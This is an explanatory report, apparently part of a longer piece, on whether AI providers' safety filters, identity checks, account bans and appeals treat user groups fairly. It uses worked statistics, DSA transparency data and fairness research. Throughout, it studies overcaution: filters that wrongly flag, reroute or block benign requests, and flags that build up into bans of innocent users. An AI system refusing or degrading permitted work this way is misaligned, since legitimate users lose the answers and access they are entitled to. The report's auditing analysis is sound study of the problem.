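In February 2026, a fault in OpenAI's cybersecurity checks flagged some GPT-5.3-Codex users who had done nothing suspicious. The system sent flagged users' requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reports that replies became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on logging and found on 12 February that GPT-5.2 had produced a reply.

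*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a message telling affected users that they could verify their identity to get the newer model back. Notices about the rerouting were still only planned. People discussing the incident soon said the bug appeared to be fixed, but the number of affected users isn't public.

The remedy unfairly made users show identity documents to undo a mistake by OpenAI's system, and anyone without suitable documents had to wait for the repair. Verification also didn't reliably prevent rerouting, since the user in *Ask HN* reported being rerouted again after passing the check. Auditors should record which model answered each request, because a silent switch looks like ordinary service.

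*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post about OpenAI's coding tool, collects further user complaints that ordinary programming words such as "token" and "sync" triggered flags. Some users also reported that wrongly flagged accounts couldn't access the verification process. These individual complaints can't show how common the problem was.

### Who can pass

Documents are the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic's identity check rejects temporary papers, as described earlier, and some people with genuine passports fail face scans. McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, reports that a British government review of identity-check companies found gaps in both demographic testing and alternatives to biometrics. The review gives reason to ask any company that sells such checks how often they fail for each group,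 although it wasn't about AI providers.

Some people are ineligible before the check begins, because Daybreak isn't available in every region and OpenAI can't approve anyone where it isn't. A hospital security analyst in an excluded region gets the standard filter however good her credentials are.

**Employers** matter most in biology, where OpenAI considers only eligible researchers at approved organizations, so independent scientists can't apply alone. Anthropic's team plan for scientists, a subscription that doesn't lift the filters, has a similar rule. Only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register, and they can then add the rest of the laboratory. In cybersecurity, having an employer can make it harder to apply. OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security on company-managed accounts, so employees who use them depend on their company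 to apply.

**Cost** is probably minor for a salaried professional but may matter to a student in a poor country, who needs a paid plan and a physical key before the identity check can start.

Users can lose access after passing verification. After OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It invited their owners to reapply under the current rules but did not promise approval.

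These are reasons to expect unequal access, but nobody appears to have measured it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published approval rates by country, employer or any other group. A provider could count how many people in each group start the process, finish it and are approved. It could also run an outcome test, as Becker suggested for loans, by comparing how often approved applicants from different countries later misuse their access. Infra-marginality could distort the result of that test. Neither measure would include people who never applied because they had no passport or no key.

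### When a topic threshold acts as a group threshold

A topic threshold treats a request the same way whoever sends it, while a group threshold treats it differently depending on the sender. A US government order issued on 12 June 2026 is a clear example of a group threshold. It required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whatever they were asking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

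A topic threshold can have a similar effect on people who deal with the topic outside work. Anthropic expected the August revision to stop blocking questions about symptoms and lab results, among other questions. Until then, people with chronic illnesses probably triggered the filter more often than healthy people, though being ill is no sign of planning misuse. Patients also have less reason to accept the extra inconvenience than biologists, who might reasonably see some of it as part of their job.

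A filter can also favour one group by setting different thresholds for different topics. Suppose it flags questions about herbal remedies when the risk of misuse reaches 1%, and questions about prescription drugs when it reaches 5%, although misuse of either would do equal harm. If 80% of group B's borderline requests concern herbal remedies and the rest concern prescription drugs, while group A's proportions are the reverse, the average threshold is 1.8% for group B and 4.2% for group A. The rules don't mention either group, but they flag group B on weaker evidence for the same harm. To detect this, an auditor can compare the implied thresholds for topics of equal severity, then check who asks about each. If misuse of prescription drugs did less harm, the higher threshold would be justified and the gap would reflect only what each group asks about.

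Exemptions are harder to classify. Suppose two virologists send the same question, and the one with a passport and an approved employer gets the full model while the other gets a weaker one. The provider may be applying the same risk threshold to both, but estimating a higher risk for the second virologist because it knows less about her. If so, her complaint is about missing information, and raising the cut-off for her country or employer would be the wrong remedy. The provider should instead let her supply other evidence, such as a reference from a hospital or professional body. If it accepts such evidence from some countries but refuses to consider it from others, it is applying a group threshold.

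## Account flags, bans and appeals

When a filter reroutes a virologist's harmless question, she gets a worse answer to that question. If the provider also counts the flag against her account, enough of these flags can get her banned. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as one reason for a ban. OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it chooses a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Neither company says how many flags lead to a ban.

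### How small gaps grow

Suppose a provider bans any account after three flags. Every user sends 500 requests, all benign, and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of group A's requests and 0.2% of group B's. If *n* is the number of requests and *p* the false positive rate, the chance that an innocent user gets at least three flags is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½*n*(*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻².

This comes to 1.4% for group A and 8.0% for group B. The filter is wrong twice as often about group B's requests, but the provider bans group B's innocent users 5.6 times as often.

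| Requests per user | Innocent users banned, A | Innocent users banned, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015% | 0.11% | 7.4 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 8.0% | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 32% | 76% | 2.4 |

When flags are rare, the chance of getting three is roughly proportional to the cube of the false positive rate, so doubling the rate multiplies the chance by almost eight. The ratio between the two groups' ban rates is smaller for heavy users because the rule bans so many of them in both groups. A provider could protect heavy users by letting old flags expire or by counting flags as a share of requests.

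The calculation assumes that a user's false flags are independent of each other. Real flags probably cluster, because a person who writes in a dialect or works on viruses will keep doing so. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% in both groups, but group B's false flags all fall on a tenth of its users, whose rate is therefore 1%. The provider then bans about 88% of those users, or 8.8% of group B's innocent users, compared with 1.4% of group A's. An auditor who compared only false positive rates per request would find no difference between the groups.

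Closer monitoring of flagged accounts can widen the gap between the groups' ban rates. As described earlier, OpenAI can apply extra checks to all requests from an account that has sent many risky-looking ones. Suppose that in the original example, an account's first flag doubles the false positive rate for its later requests. The provider would then ban 4.5% of group A's innocent users and 20.5% of group B's. The ratio between these rates is slightly lower than before, but the gap grows from 6.6 to 16 percentage points. The extra checks also distort the provider's records. About 63% of group B's innocent users get at least one false flag, compared with 39% of group A's. If misusers in group B also attract more flags, the provider will watch them more closely and catch more of their misuse. Group B may then appear to misuse the system more than it does.

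Having a person check each flag before it counts would greatly reduce wrongful bans. If reviewers removed 90% of false flags in both groups, the rule would ban about 0.002% of group A's innocent users and 0.015% of group B's. The ratio between the two rates would be higher than before, but very few innocent users would lose their accounts. This works only if the reviewers understand both groups equally well and the software acts on their decisions.

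A fault at the chat platform Discord shows how the second condition can fail. Discord's software matches uploaded images against known harmful material, and staff review the matches. According to the AI Incident Database's *Discord users* (2026), a bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans and stopped the system from automatically restoring accounts that had been cleared. Discord wrongly banned about 8,000 users from May onwards, and about 200 more over one weekend in July because of images with grids, such as chessboards. In an apology quoted by GMX, Discord said that everyone affected has their account back.

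Flags can also add up across people. Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across their entire account. A company whose users mostly belong to group B would collect false flags twice as fast as one that serves group A. Anthropic can also pause a whole organization because of unusual activity, which locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing.

### Anthropic's ban figures

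Anthropic has published half-yearly totals since the second half of 2024. In the most recent period, Anthropic (2026) recorded 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
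| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic could have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or wrongly banned one large batch of accounts and then restored it, and the totals don't show which.

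Many of these bans may have nothing to do with dangerous requests. In its first two sets of figures, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). For late 2025, it added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). A person can therefore be banned for asking for help with malware or for opening an account in an unsupported country. One person can also own many banned accounts. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or by language, country or any other user group.

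### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

If every reversal was justified, the latest figures establish only that at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, were wrong. Applying the 10.6% reversal rate for appeals to all bans would give 1.2 million mistakes, but that estimate is unreliable because about 96 or 97 of every 100 bans led to no appeal, and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical.

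In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy illustrates the problem with Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was blocking at least some more innocent posts, but not as a measure of how many, because some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others. The jump in Anthropic's reversals is likewise a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many mistakes were made.

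Let *w* be the share of a group's bans that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly banned users who appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

reversal rate = *wa* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*].

The rate depends on *a* and *b* as much as on *w*. In the following invented example, the provider makes twice as many mistakes about group B, but B's wrongly banned users appeal a third as often. The overall share of bans that users appeal is close to Anthropic's.

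| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong bans | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Appeals by wrongly banned users | 60 (30%) | 40 (10%) |
| Appeals by rightly banned users | 294 (3%) | 288 (3%) |
| **Reversal rate** | **60/354 = 17%** | **40/328 = 12%** |

The provider treats group B worse, but an outsider who saw only the reversal rates would conclude the opposite. Dividing reversals by bans is also misleading, because it gives 0.6% for group A and 0.4% for group B. Reversal rates also depend on how many misusers appeal. If spammers in one group automatically appealed every ban, that group's reversal rate would fall even though nothing had changed for its innocent members.

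Such differences seem likely because some users don't know they can appeal, can't write a convincing appeal in a language the reviewers read, or don't trust the company to listen. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which is easy for most people but hard for someone who has lost access to the email address. OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process may lead to penalties. The warning is meant for people who send plainly unfounded notices, but it could also deter an innocent user who isn't sure which rule she is accused of breaking.

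The remedy is to review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, as described earlier for requests.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on how they moderate content. Under Article 15 of the text published by the Council of the EU, these reports must give the number of complaints, how they were decided and how many decisions were reversed. Services that use automated moderation must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large services report twice a year and others once, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Small firms are generally exempt.

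The Act also requires a hosting service that suspends an account for a violation to tell the user the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. An online platform must give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and it can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, but its decision isn't binding. These rules fit a ban better than a single refused prompt, because they mainly concern restrictions on users' posts and accounts.

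Article 42 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires accuracy figures for each official EU language. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a comparison between groups of users, but it covers only the 24 official languages, which leaves out Arabic and Turkish. A figure for German would also combine standard German with Bavarian, even though OpenAI's moderation service handled the two differently in the audit by Kim and colleagues. The requirement is also worded to apply only to very large online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine instead, so OpenAI may not have to publish accuracy by language.

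It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the chat interface doesn't always search the web, and that the Commission has not designated it separately. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system".

OpenAI already reports on more than search. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT's chat interface, customized GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora among the services covered. But OpenAI counts warnings in the same category as suspensions of service, so that category doesn't show how many users lost access. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it also counts both.

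Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the DSA's scope. It says the model's training and prompt classifiers are separate protections that also apply outside that scope. Its DSA figures therefore probably omit most refusals and blocked requests.

### What the first standardized reports show

Since July 2025, services have had to use a common template for these reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first results from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The results show what the rules produce, although these platforms aren't AI chatbots.

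Only four of the eight platforms reported accuracy by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

The overall figures include precision, which is another name for the hit rate, and recall, the share of all violations that the system catches.

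| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (hit rate) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The YouTube row shows why accuracy, the measure named in the law, is a poor one. If all three figures describe the same posts, about 1% of those posts broke the rules and the system caught roughly one violation in 670. A system that never flagged anything would have scored the same 98.9%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei (2023) had already called for a clearer definition of accuracy in the law. The problem would be worse for dangerous requests to a chatbot, which are probably much rarer than rule-breaking posts.

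Precision by language is more useful, because it would let outsiders compare hit rates between languages. The robust outcome test also needs flag rates, which depend on the total amount of content in each language, and Article 15 doesn't require services to publish that. The number of flags is also uncertain. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to an EU database, which should match their own reports. But YouTube reports taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content for violating its terms, while the database has 0.17 million. For Snapchat, the figures are 19.79 million and 0.69 million. The database records don't identify users, so outsiders can't use them to count how many flags each account received before a ban.

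### What independent appeals show

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under the DSA, received more than 24,000 disputes about social media from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible. The report doesn't cover chatbots.

In the nearly 3,000 cases where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a user's content (false flags) and 63% of decisions to leave reported content up (missed violations). Most of the reviewed cases concerned content the platform had left up.

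The evidence on account suspensions is limited. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but reviewed fewer than 150, because platforms usually didn't send the content that had led to the suspension. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. In more than 7,000 disputes, mostly about suspensions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had sent nothing. Counting those rulings as platform errors would raise the overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Leaving them out lets platforms influence which cases are counted. If platforms mostly send content for the cases they expect to win, the 35% figure underestimates how often suspensions are wrong.

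Facebook puts its precision at 96%, while Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. These figures could both be right. If 4% of the roughly 172 million actions Facebook took on its own initiative in half a year were wrong, it made almost seven million mistakes. The centre reviewed only 341 Facebook removals in a year, and these came from people who felt strongly enough to bring a dispute.

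The number of disputes also depends on whether a community has an organization that files them. Users can dispute decisions about content in most EU languages, but they have to fill in the form in one of seven. Lithuanian and Slovak aren't among the seven, yet Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Slovakia may rank so high largely because digiQ, a Slovak association, submits disputes about hate speech. A community with such an association can file many disputes even if another community that suffers as many wrong decisions files almost none.

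### What an outsider would need

To run an outcome test on bans, an outsider needs each group's ban rate and the share of its bans that were right. Suppose groups A and B have 100,000 accounts each. In each group, 1,000 accounts belong to real misusers, all of whom the provider bans, and everyone else follows the first example in this section, with 500 benign requests and a ban after three flags. The provider could publish the following:

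| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts banned for misuse | 2,419 | 8,932 |
| Bans reviewed, chosen at random | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewed bans that were right | 82 | 22 |
| **Ban rate** | **2.4%** | **8.9%** |
| **Hit rate** | **41%** | **11%** |

Group B has a higher ban rate and a lower hit rate, so by the robust outcome test, the provider bans Group B's members on weaker evidence. The filter's false positive rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 200 reviews per group are enough to make the difference in bans clear. Auditors can therefore use bans to look for bias that is hard to detect in single requests.

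The provider would have to separate bans for misuse from bans for unsupported regions or other violations of its terms, and state what counts as a correct ban. The reviewers shouldn't know the user's group, unless they need to know the dialect to understand the messages. Publishing the same figures for warnings and temporary restrictions would show at which stage a gap arises. Language would be the easiest grouping to start with. A few hundred extra reviews per language would add little to the work of handling appeals at Anthropic, which received 398,000 of them in six months.

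Some of this data could become available without full publication. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and how well OpenAI limits them. These requests might yield ban rates by language, but OpenAI could supply hit rates only if it had reviewed a fair sample of its bans. If the designation turns out to cover only search, researchers may have no right to data about bans over ordinary chats.

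## Equal thresholds, equal error rates or equal burdens

A filter that applies the same risk threshold to everyone can still flag a larger share of one group's benign requests. In the running example, where the threshold is 10% for everyone, the filter flags 27 of group A's roughly 975 benign requests (2.8%) and 50 of group B's 943 (5.3%).

People who want equal thresholds would accept this filter, because it treats two requests with the same risk in the same way. People who want equal error rates would reject it, because a benign request from group B is almost twice as likely to trigger a flag as one from group A. A third standard, equal burdens, compares the average harm that wrong flags do to innocent users in each group, counting a lost account as worse than a slow reply. If each group has 100 innocent users, they get an average of 0.27 wrong flags per person in group A and 0.5 in group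 B.

### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Let *b* be a group's base rate, *h* its hit rate and *m* the share of its misuse that the filter misses. The filter correctly flags a share *b*(1 − *m*) of the group's requests, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − *h*)/*h* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of requests that are benign, 1 − *b*, gives

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*)/*h* × (1 − *m*).

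Suppose flags are correct equally often for two groups, and the filter misses the same share of misuse in both. The group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the filter makes no wrong flags or catches no misuse. Under these conditions, the false positive rate is proportional to *b*/(1 − *b*), which in the running example is 2.4 times as large for group B as for group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel credit this result to Chouldechova, who published it in 2017.

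*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups. Let *x* be the average score of a group's benign requests and *y* the average score of its misuse. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of misuse cases, so

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, or equivalently *x* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *y*).

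If the base rates differ, a calibrated score can have the same average on benign requests (*x*) and the same average on harmful requests (*y*) in both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the running example, a score equal to the true risk would average 1.4% on group A's benign requests and 2.4% on group B's.

A provider can equalize one kind of error across groups and keep its scores calibrated. But Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions.

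### The case for one threshold

To bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's, the provider could let through 30 of the 50 group B requests that have a 20% risk. This would avoid 24 wrong flags and miss six more cases of misuse. A 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, so if each wrong flag counts as one unit of harm, the change would avoid 24 units and cause 54. It would also treat group A's requests more harshly than group B's at the same 20% risk.

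The provider could instead raise group A's rate by flagging 26 of its requests that have a 5% risk. That would block about 25 innocent requests and stop about one case of misuse, but it would not help group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the same problem with data on defendants in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If a court should detain anyone with a risk above 25%, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to set thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these thresholds, but the surrounding argument makes sense only with the figures given here.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. Courts would also release more high-risk black defendants, making black communities less safe, because most victims of violent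 crime know the offender.

That last point doesn't carry over well to AI filters. A phishing email written by a member of group B may go to anyone, so leniency toward group B could benefit its members but harm others. A single threshold minimizes total harm but isn't necessarily best for each group. Bakalar and colleagues describe a similar conflict over spam, where people who post want less filtering than people who read do.

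They also object to equal error rates because these rates depend on messages no filter would ever block, such as "Happy birthday!" If group B sent 900 more messages like that, its false positive rate would fall from 5.3% to 2.7%, slightly below group A's, though the filter would still block the same 50 innocent requests. This is a strong objection to counting errors per request, but the burden per person would stay at 0.5 wrong flags.

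Misusers could also exploit a rule that equalizes the share of misuse the filter misses. The filter misses about 13% of group B's misuse. If the group's misusers sent 100 more requests so blatant that the filter caught them all, that share would fall below 5%. To bring it back to 13%, the provider would have to let through more of the group's other misuse.

### The case against one threshold

Innocent members of Group B are flagged more often partly because their requests resemble those of the group's misusers. The innocent members did nothing to cause this and can do little about it.

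The complaint is strongest when the filter uses group membership as evidence. Suppose a question has an 8% risk when it comes from group A and a 15% risk when it comes from group B, because group B includes more scammers. A filter that uses the sender's group and blocks anything above a 10% risk will answer group A and block group B, although 85% of the people in group B who ask are innocent. If the groups ask equally often and the filter ignores group membership, it will estimate the risk at 11.5% and block both groups.

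Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally take group membership into account when it improves accuracy. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women because scores that ignore sex, like the COMPAS scores described earlier, overstate women's risk of reoffending. The argument is persuasive when using group membership corrects an overestimate for a disadvantaged group. It is harder to accept when it makes a filter more likely to flag someone because of her religion, even if the arithmetic is the same. A provider could avoid both inaccurate estimates and extra scrutiny based on group membership by finding better evidence about the individual request.

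A wrong flag may also harm some people more than others. Bakalar and colleagues suggest that a court might treat wrongful imprisonment as worse for groups that later suffer more for having a record. Similarly, a wrong flag does more harm to a user who already has two and will lose her account at three. If a wrong flag did twice as much harm in group B, the right threshold for that group would rise from 10% to 18%. This would not change any decisions in the running example, because every group B request that the filter flags has a risk of at least 20%. Wrong flags would have to be more than 2.25 times as harmful to group B to justify letting the 20% requests through. A provider that wants to justify a higher threshold this way therefore needs to estimate the difference in harm.

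Finally, the measured risks may be wrong. If a provider trains its filter on past bans that reflect closer monitoring of group B, the filter will overstate that group's risk, and a single score threshold will flag its members at a lower true risk than other users. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree this is a serious problem. They note that practitioners in criminal justice try to reduce it by predicting arrests for violent offences, where enforcement is thought to be more even than for minor drug crimes. Equalizing error rates doesn't solve the problem, because those rates also depend on who is labelled innocent.

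### When a filter understands one group less well

Differing base rates can't explain every gap. In the earlier bell-curve example, 5% of requests are misuse in both standard English and a dialect, and the filter flags requests in either one at a 10% risk. The table adds a second dialect that the filter can barely interpret.

| Requests in | Harmful request ranked above a harmless one | Benign requests flagged | Misuse caught |
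|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 98% of the time | 4.0% | 89% |
| Dialect 1 | 86% | 10.6% | 60% |
| Dialect 2 | 64% | 4.1% | 11% |

Better training could remove the gap in wrong flags between standard English and dialect 1 without any conflict between fairness standards. An auditor who checked only thresholds would miss the gap.

An auditor who checked only false positive rates would miss the problem with dialect 2. The filter rarely flags its speakers because it rarely detects risk in anything they write. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same effect in the Broward data. When they deliberately worsened the predictions for black defendants, the false positive rates for the two races became equal only once those predictions were barely better than random. The original predictions were about equally accurate for both races, although the false positive rates were far apart. An auditor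 should therefore also measure accuracy, for example by how often the filter scores a harmful request as riskier than a harmless one.

A decision-maker can also ignore useful information, as banks did through **redlining**, refusing loans to residents of minority neighbourhoods. Suppose black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but black applicants are more likely to live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood will have calibrated scores and can apply one threshold to everyone, but it will still refuse black applicants whose income and credit history show that they would repay.

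A filter could do this to speakers of a dialect. Suppose they send 800 requests with a 2% risk of misuse and 200 with a 45% risk, and the conversation before each request shows which kind it is. A filter that ignores the conversation and reacts only to the dialect will assign all 1,000 requests the average risk of 10.6% and block them all at its usual 10% threshold. The share of misuse at the cut-off is close to 10%, so examining borderline cases would reveal little wrong. Yet the filter blocks 784 innocent requests that it could have recognized as low-risk, and stops only 16 more cases of misuse than it would if it used the conversation.

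It is less clear how much a provider must spend to find such evidence. Ignoring a conversation the filter can already access is hard to defend, but collecting identity documents from every dialect speaker to improve accuracy would impose a new burden.

### Comparing people at equal risk

An auditor can detect this kind of unfairness by comparing flag rates among requests that are equally risky given all the available evidence. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) develops such a method for police stops.

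A benchmark test can mislead by adjusting for something irrelevant, as well as by leaving out something relevant. Jung and colleagues illustrate this problem, called **included-variable bias**, with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, a rule that excluded many black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. A comparison that adjusted for diplomas would have hidden the rule's effect. Similarly, if an audit of a filter adjusted for informal spelling, it could hide a bias against dialect.

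The method first estimates each person's risk from everything on record, including race. It then compares how often officers act against people of different races who have the same estimated risk, so a variable such as a diploma or informal spelling counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. The last step tests whether a factor missing from the records could explain the result.

Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people. The ratio was about 1.2 after adjusting for everything officers had recorded, and about 2 after adjusting for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon.

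The full adjustment made the gap look small because it included signs such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which barely predicted weapons. Adjusting for risk made the gap larger than in the raw figures because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people). The gap remained when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled the odds of both being frisked and having a weapon found. It also remained when they compared stops in the same kinds of place, though for Hispanic people the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6.

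In a test of the method on simulated stops, race had no direct effect on frisks, but officers relied on poor signs of risk. The full adjustment showed almost no gap. The risk adjustment correctly showed that black and Hispanic people's odds of being frisked were 1.6 to 1.7 times those of equally risky white people.

A provider could review a random sample of requests, estimate the risk of each from the whole conversation and the account's history, and then compare flag rates between user groups at each level of risk.

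The comparison may give different answers at different levels of risk. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Which group fared worse overall depends on how the auditor averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues say the law hasn't settled how to do that. Reporting the gaps at several levels of risk would therefore help.

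### Measuring the trade-off with group parity

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's "degree of infra-marginality" as the share of its decisions that differ from those a single threshold on true risk would produce. This use of the term is different from the infra-marginality problem with average hit rates.

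In the running example, the degree is zero. Letting through 30 of group B's requests to equalize false positive rates would change 30 of 2,000 decisions, a degree of 1.5%. The dialect filter that ignores the conversation has a degree of 80%, because 800 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong by this standard. By this measure, ignoring evidence departs much further from equal treatment than a modest adjustment to equalize false positive rates.

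Biswas and colleagues found that systems trained to satisfy parity between groups often had more infra-marginality, both on simulated data and on two standard datasets about incomes and medical expenses. They warn that enforcing parity can also hurt people the parity rule doesn't consider. For instance, a system that equalizes outcomes by race may disadvantage women of the favoured race.

They also prove that more accurate systems have a lower degree, within a margin that depends on the data. That margin matters for safety filters because misuse is rare and thresholds are low. In the running example, a filter that flagged only requests with a risk above 50% would make fewer mistakes overall (2.1% of requests instead of 4.5%). But it would depart from the 10% rule on 4% of requests, all of which the provider wants to block. A provider should therefore aim for better risk estimates, not simply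 fewer mistakes.

The measure requires knowing the true risks, which usually means reviewing a random sample. Biswas and colleagues suggest using group parity when the law defines the groups that matter, and a single threshold when the true risks are known. Both conditions may hold for the same filter, so this advice doesn't settle the dispute.

### What anti-discrimination law requires

American law distinguishes **disparate treatment**, which is intentional discrimination, from **disparate impact**, where a rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, whatever its author intended. *Griggs* established the disparate-impact doctrine. A gap in false positive rates could start a disparate-impact case, and the provider could respond that the filter is necessary to prevent serious harm. But federal disparate-impact law covers only certain fields, chiefly employment and housing,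 so it normally doesn't apply to a chatbot's refusal to answer a chemistry question. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The Justice Department then stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims against organizations that receive its funding (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program). The Education Department dropped the doctrine in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department has also dropped it (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). On 21 July 2026 a new rule removed it from federal credit regulations,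 though it is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

The change most relevant to AI services came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair business practices. Some former commissioners wanted to use that ban to challenge discrimination in almost any industry, which could have included chatbots. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* rejects that approach. The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, and it will not use the general ban to challenge even intentional discrimination. It still plans to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

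The FTC argues that almost every policy affects some groups differently, so companies protect themselves by balancing outcomes by race, and that this balancing is itself discrimination. This is a reasonable objection to requiring equal flag rates, but it is weaker against a rule that lets a provider defend unequal rates by showing that its filter is accurate and necessary. The FTC also criticizes estimates of race from surnames and addresses, which many audits depend on.

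These changes affect enforcement but not the underlying statutes. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law and other statutes, which neither an agency nor the president can repeal. A federal law from 1866 also bars intentional racial discrimination in contracts. It could apply to a paid chatbot subscription, but a user would have to prove intent, which is difficult when a classifier has learned a bias nobody intended.

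In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy under which federal law would override Colorado's AI law where the two conflict. The concern is that companies may make their systems less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (*Comments of Free Press*, 2026) respond that civil rights laws require companies to remedy both direct and indirect discrimination in online services.

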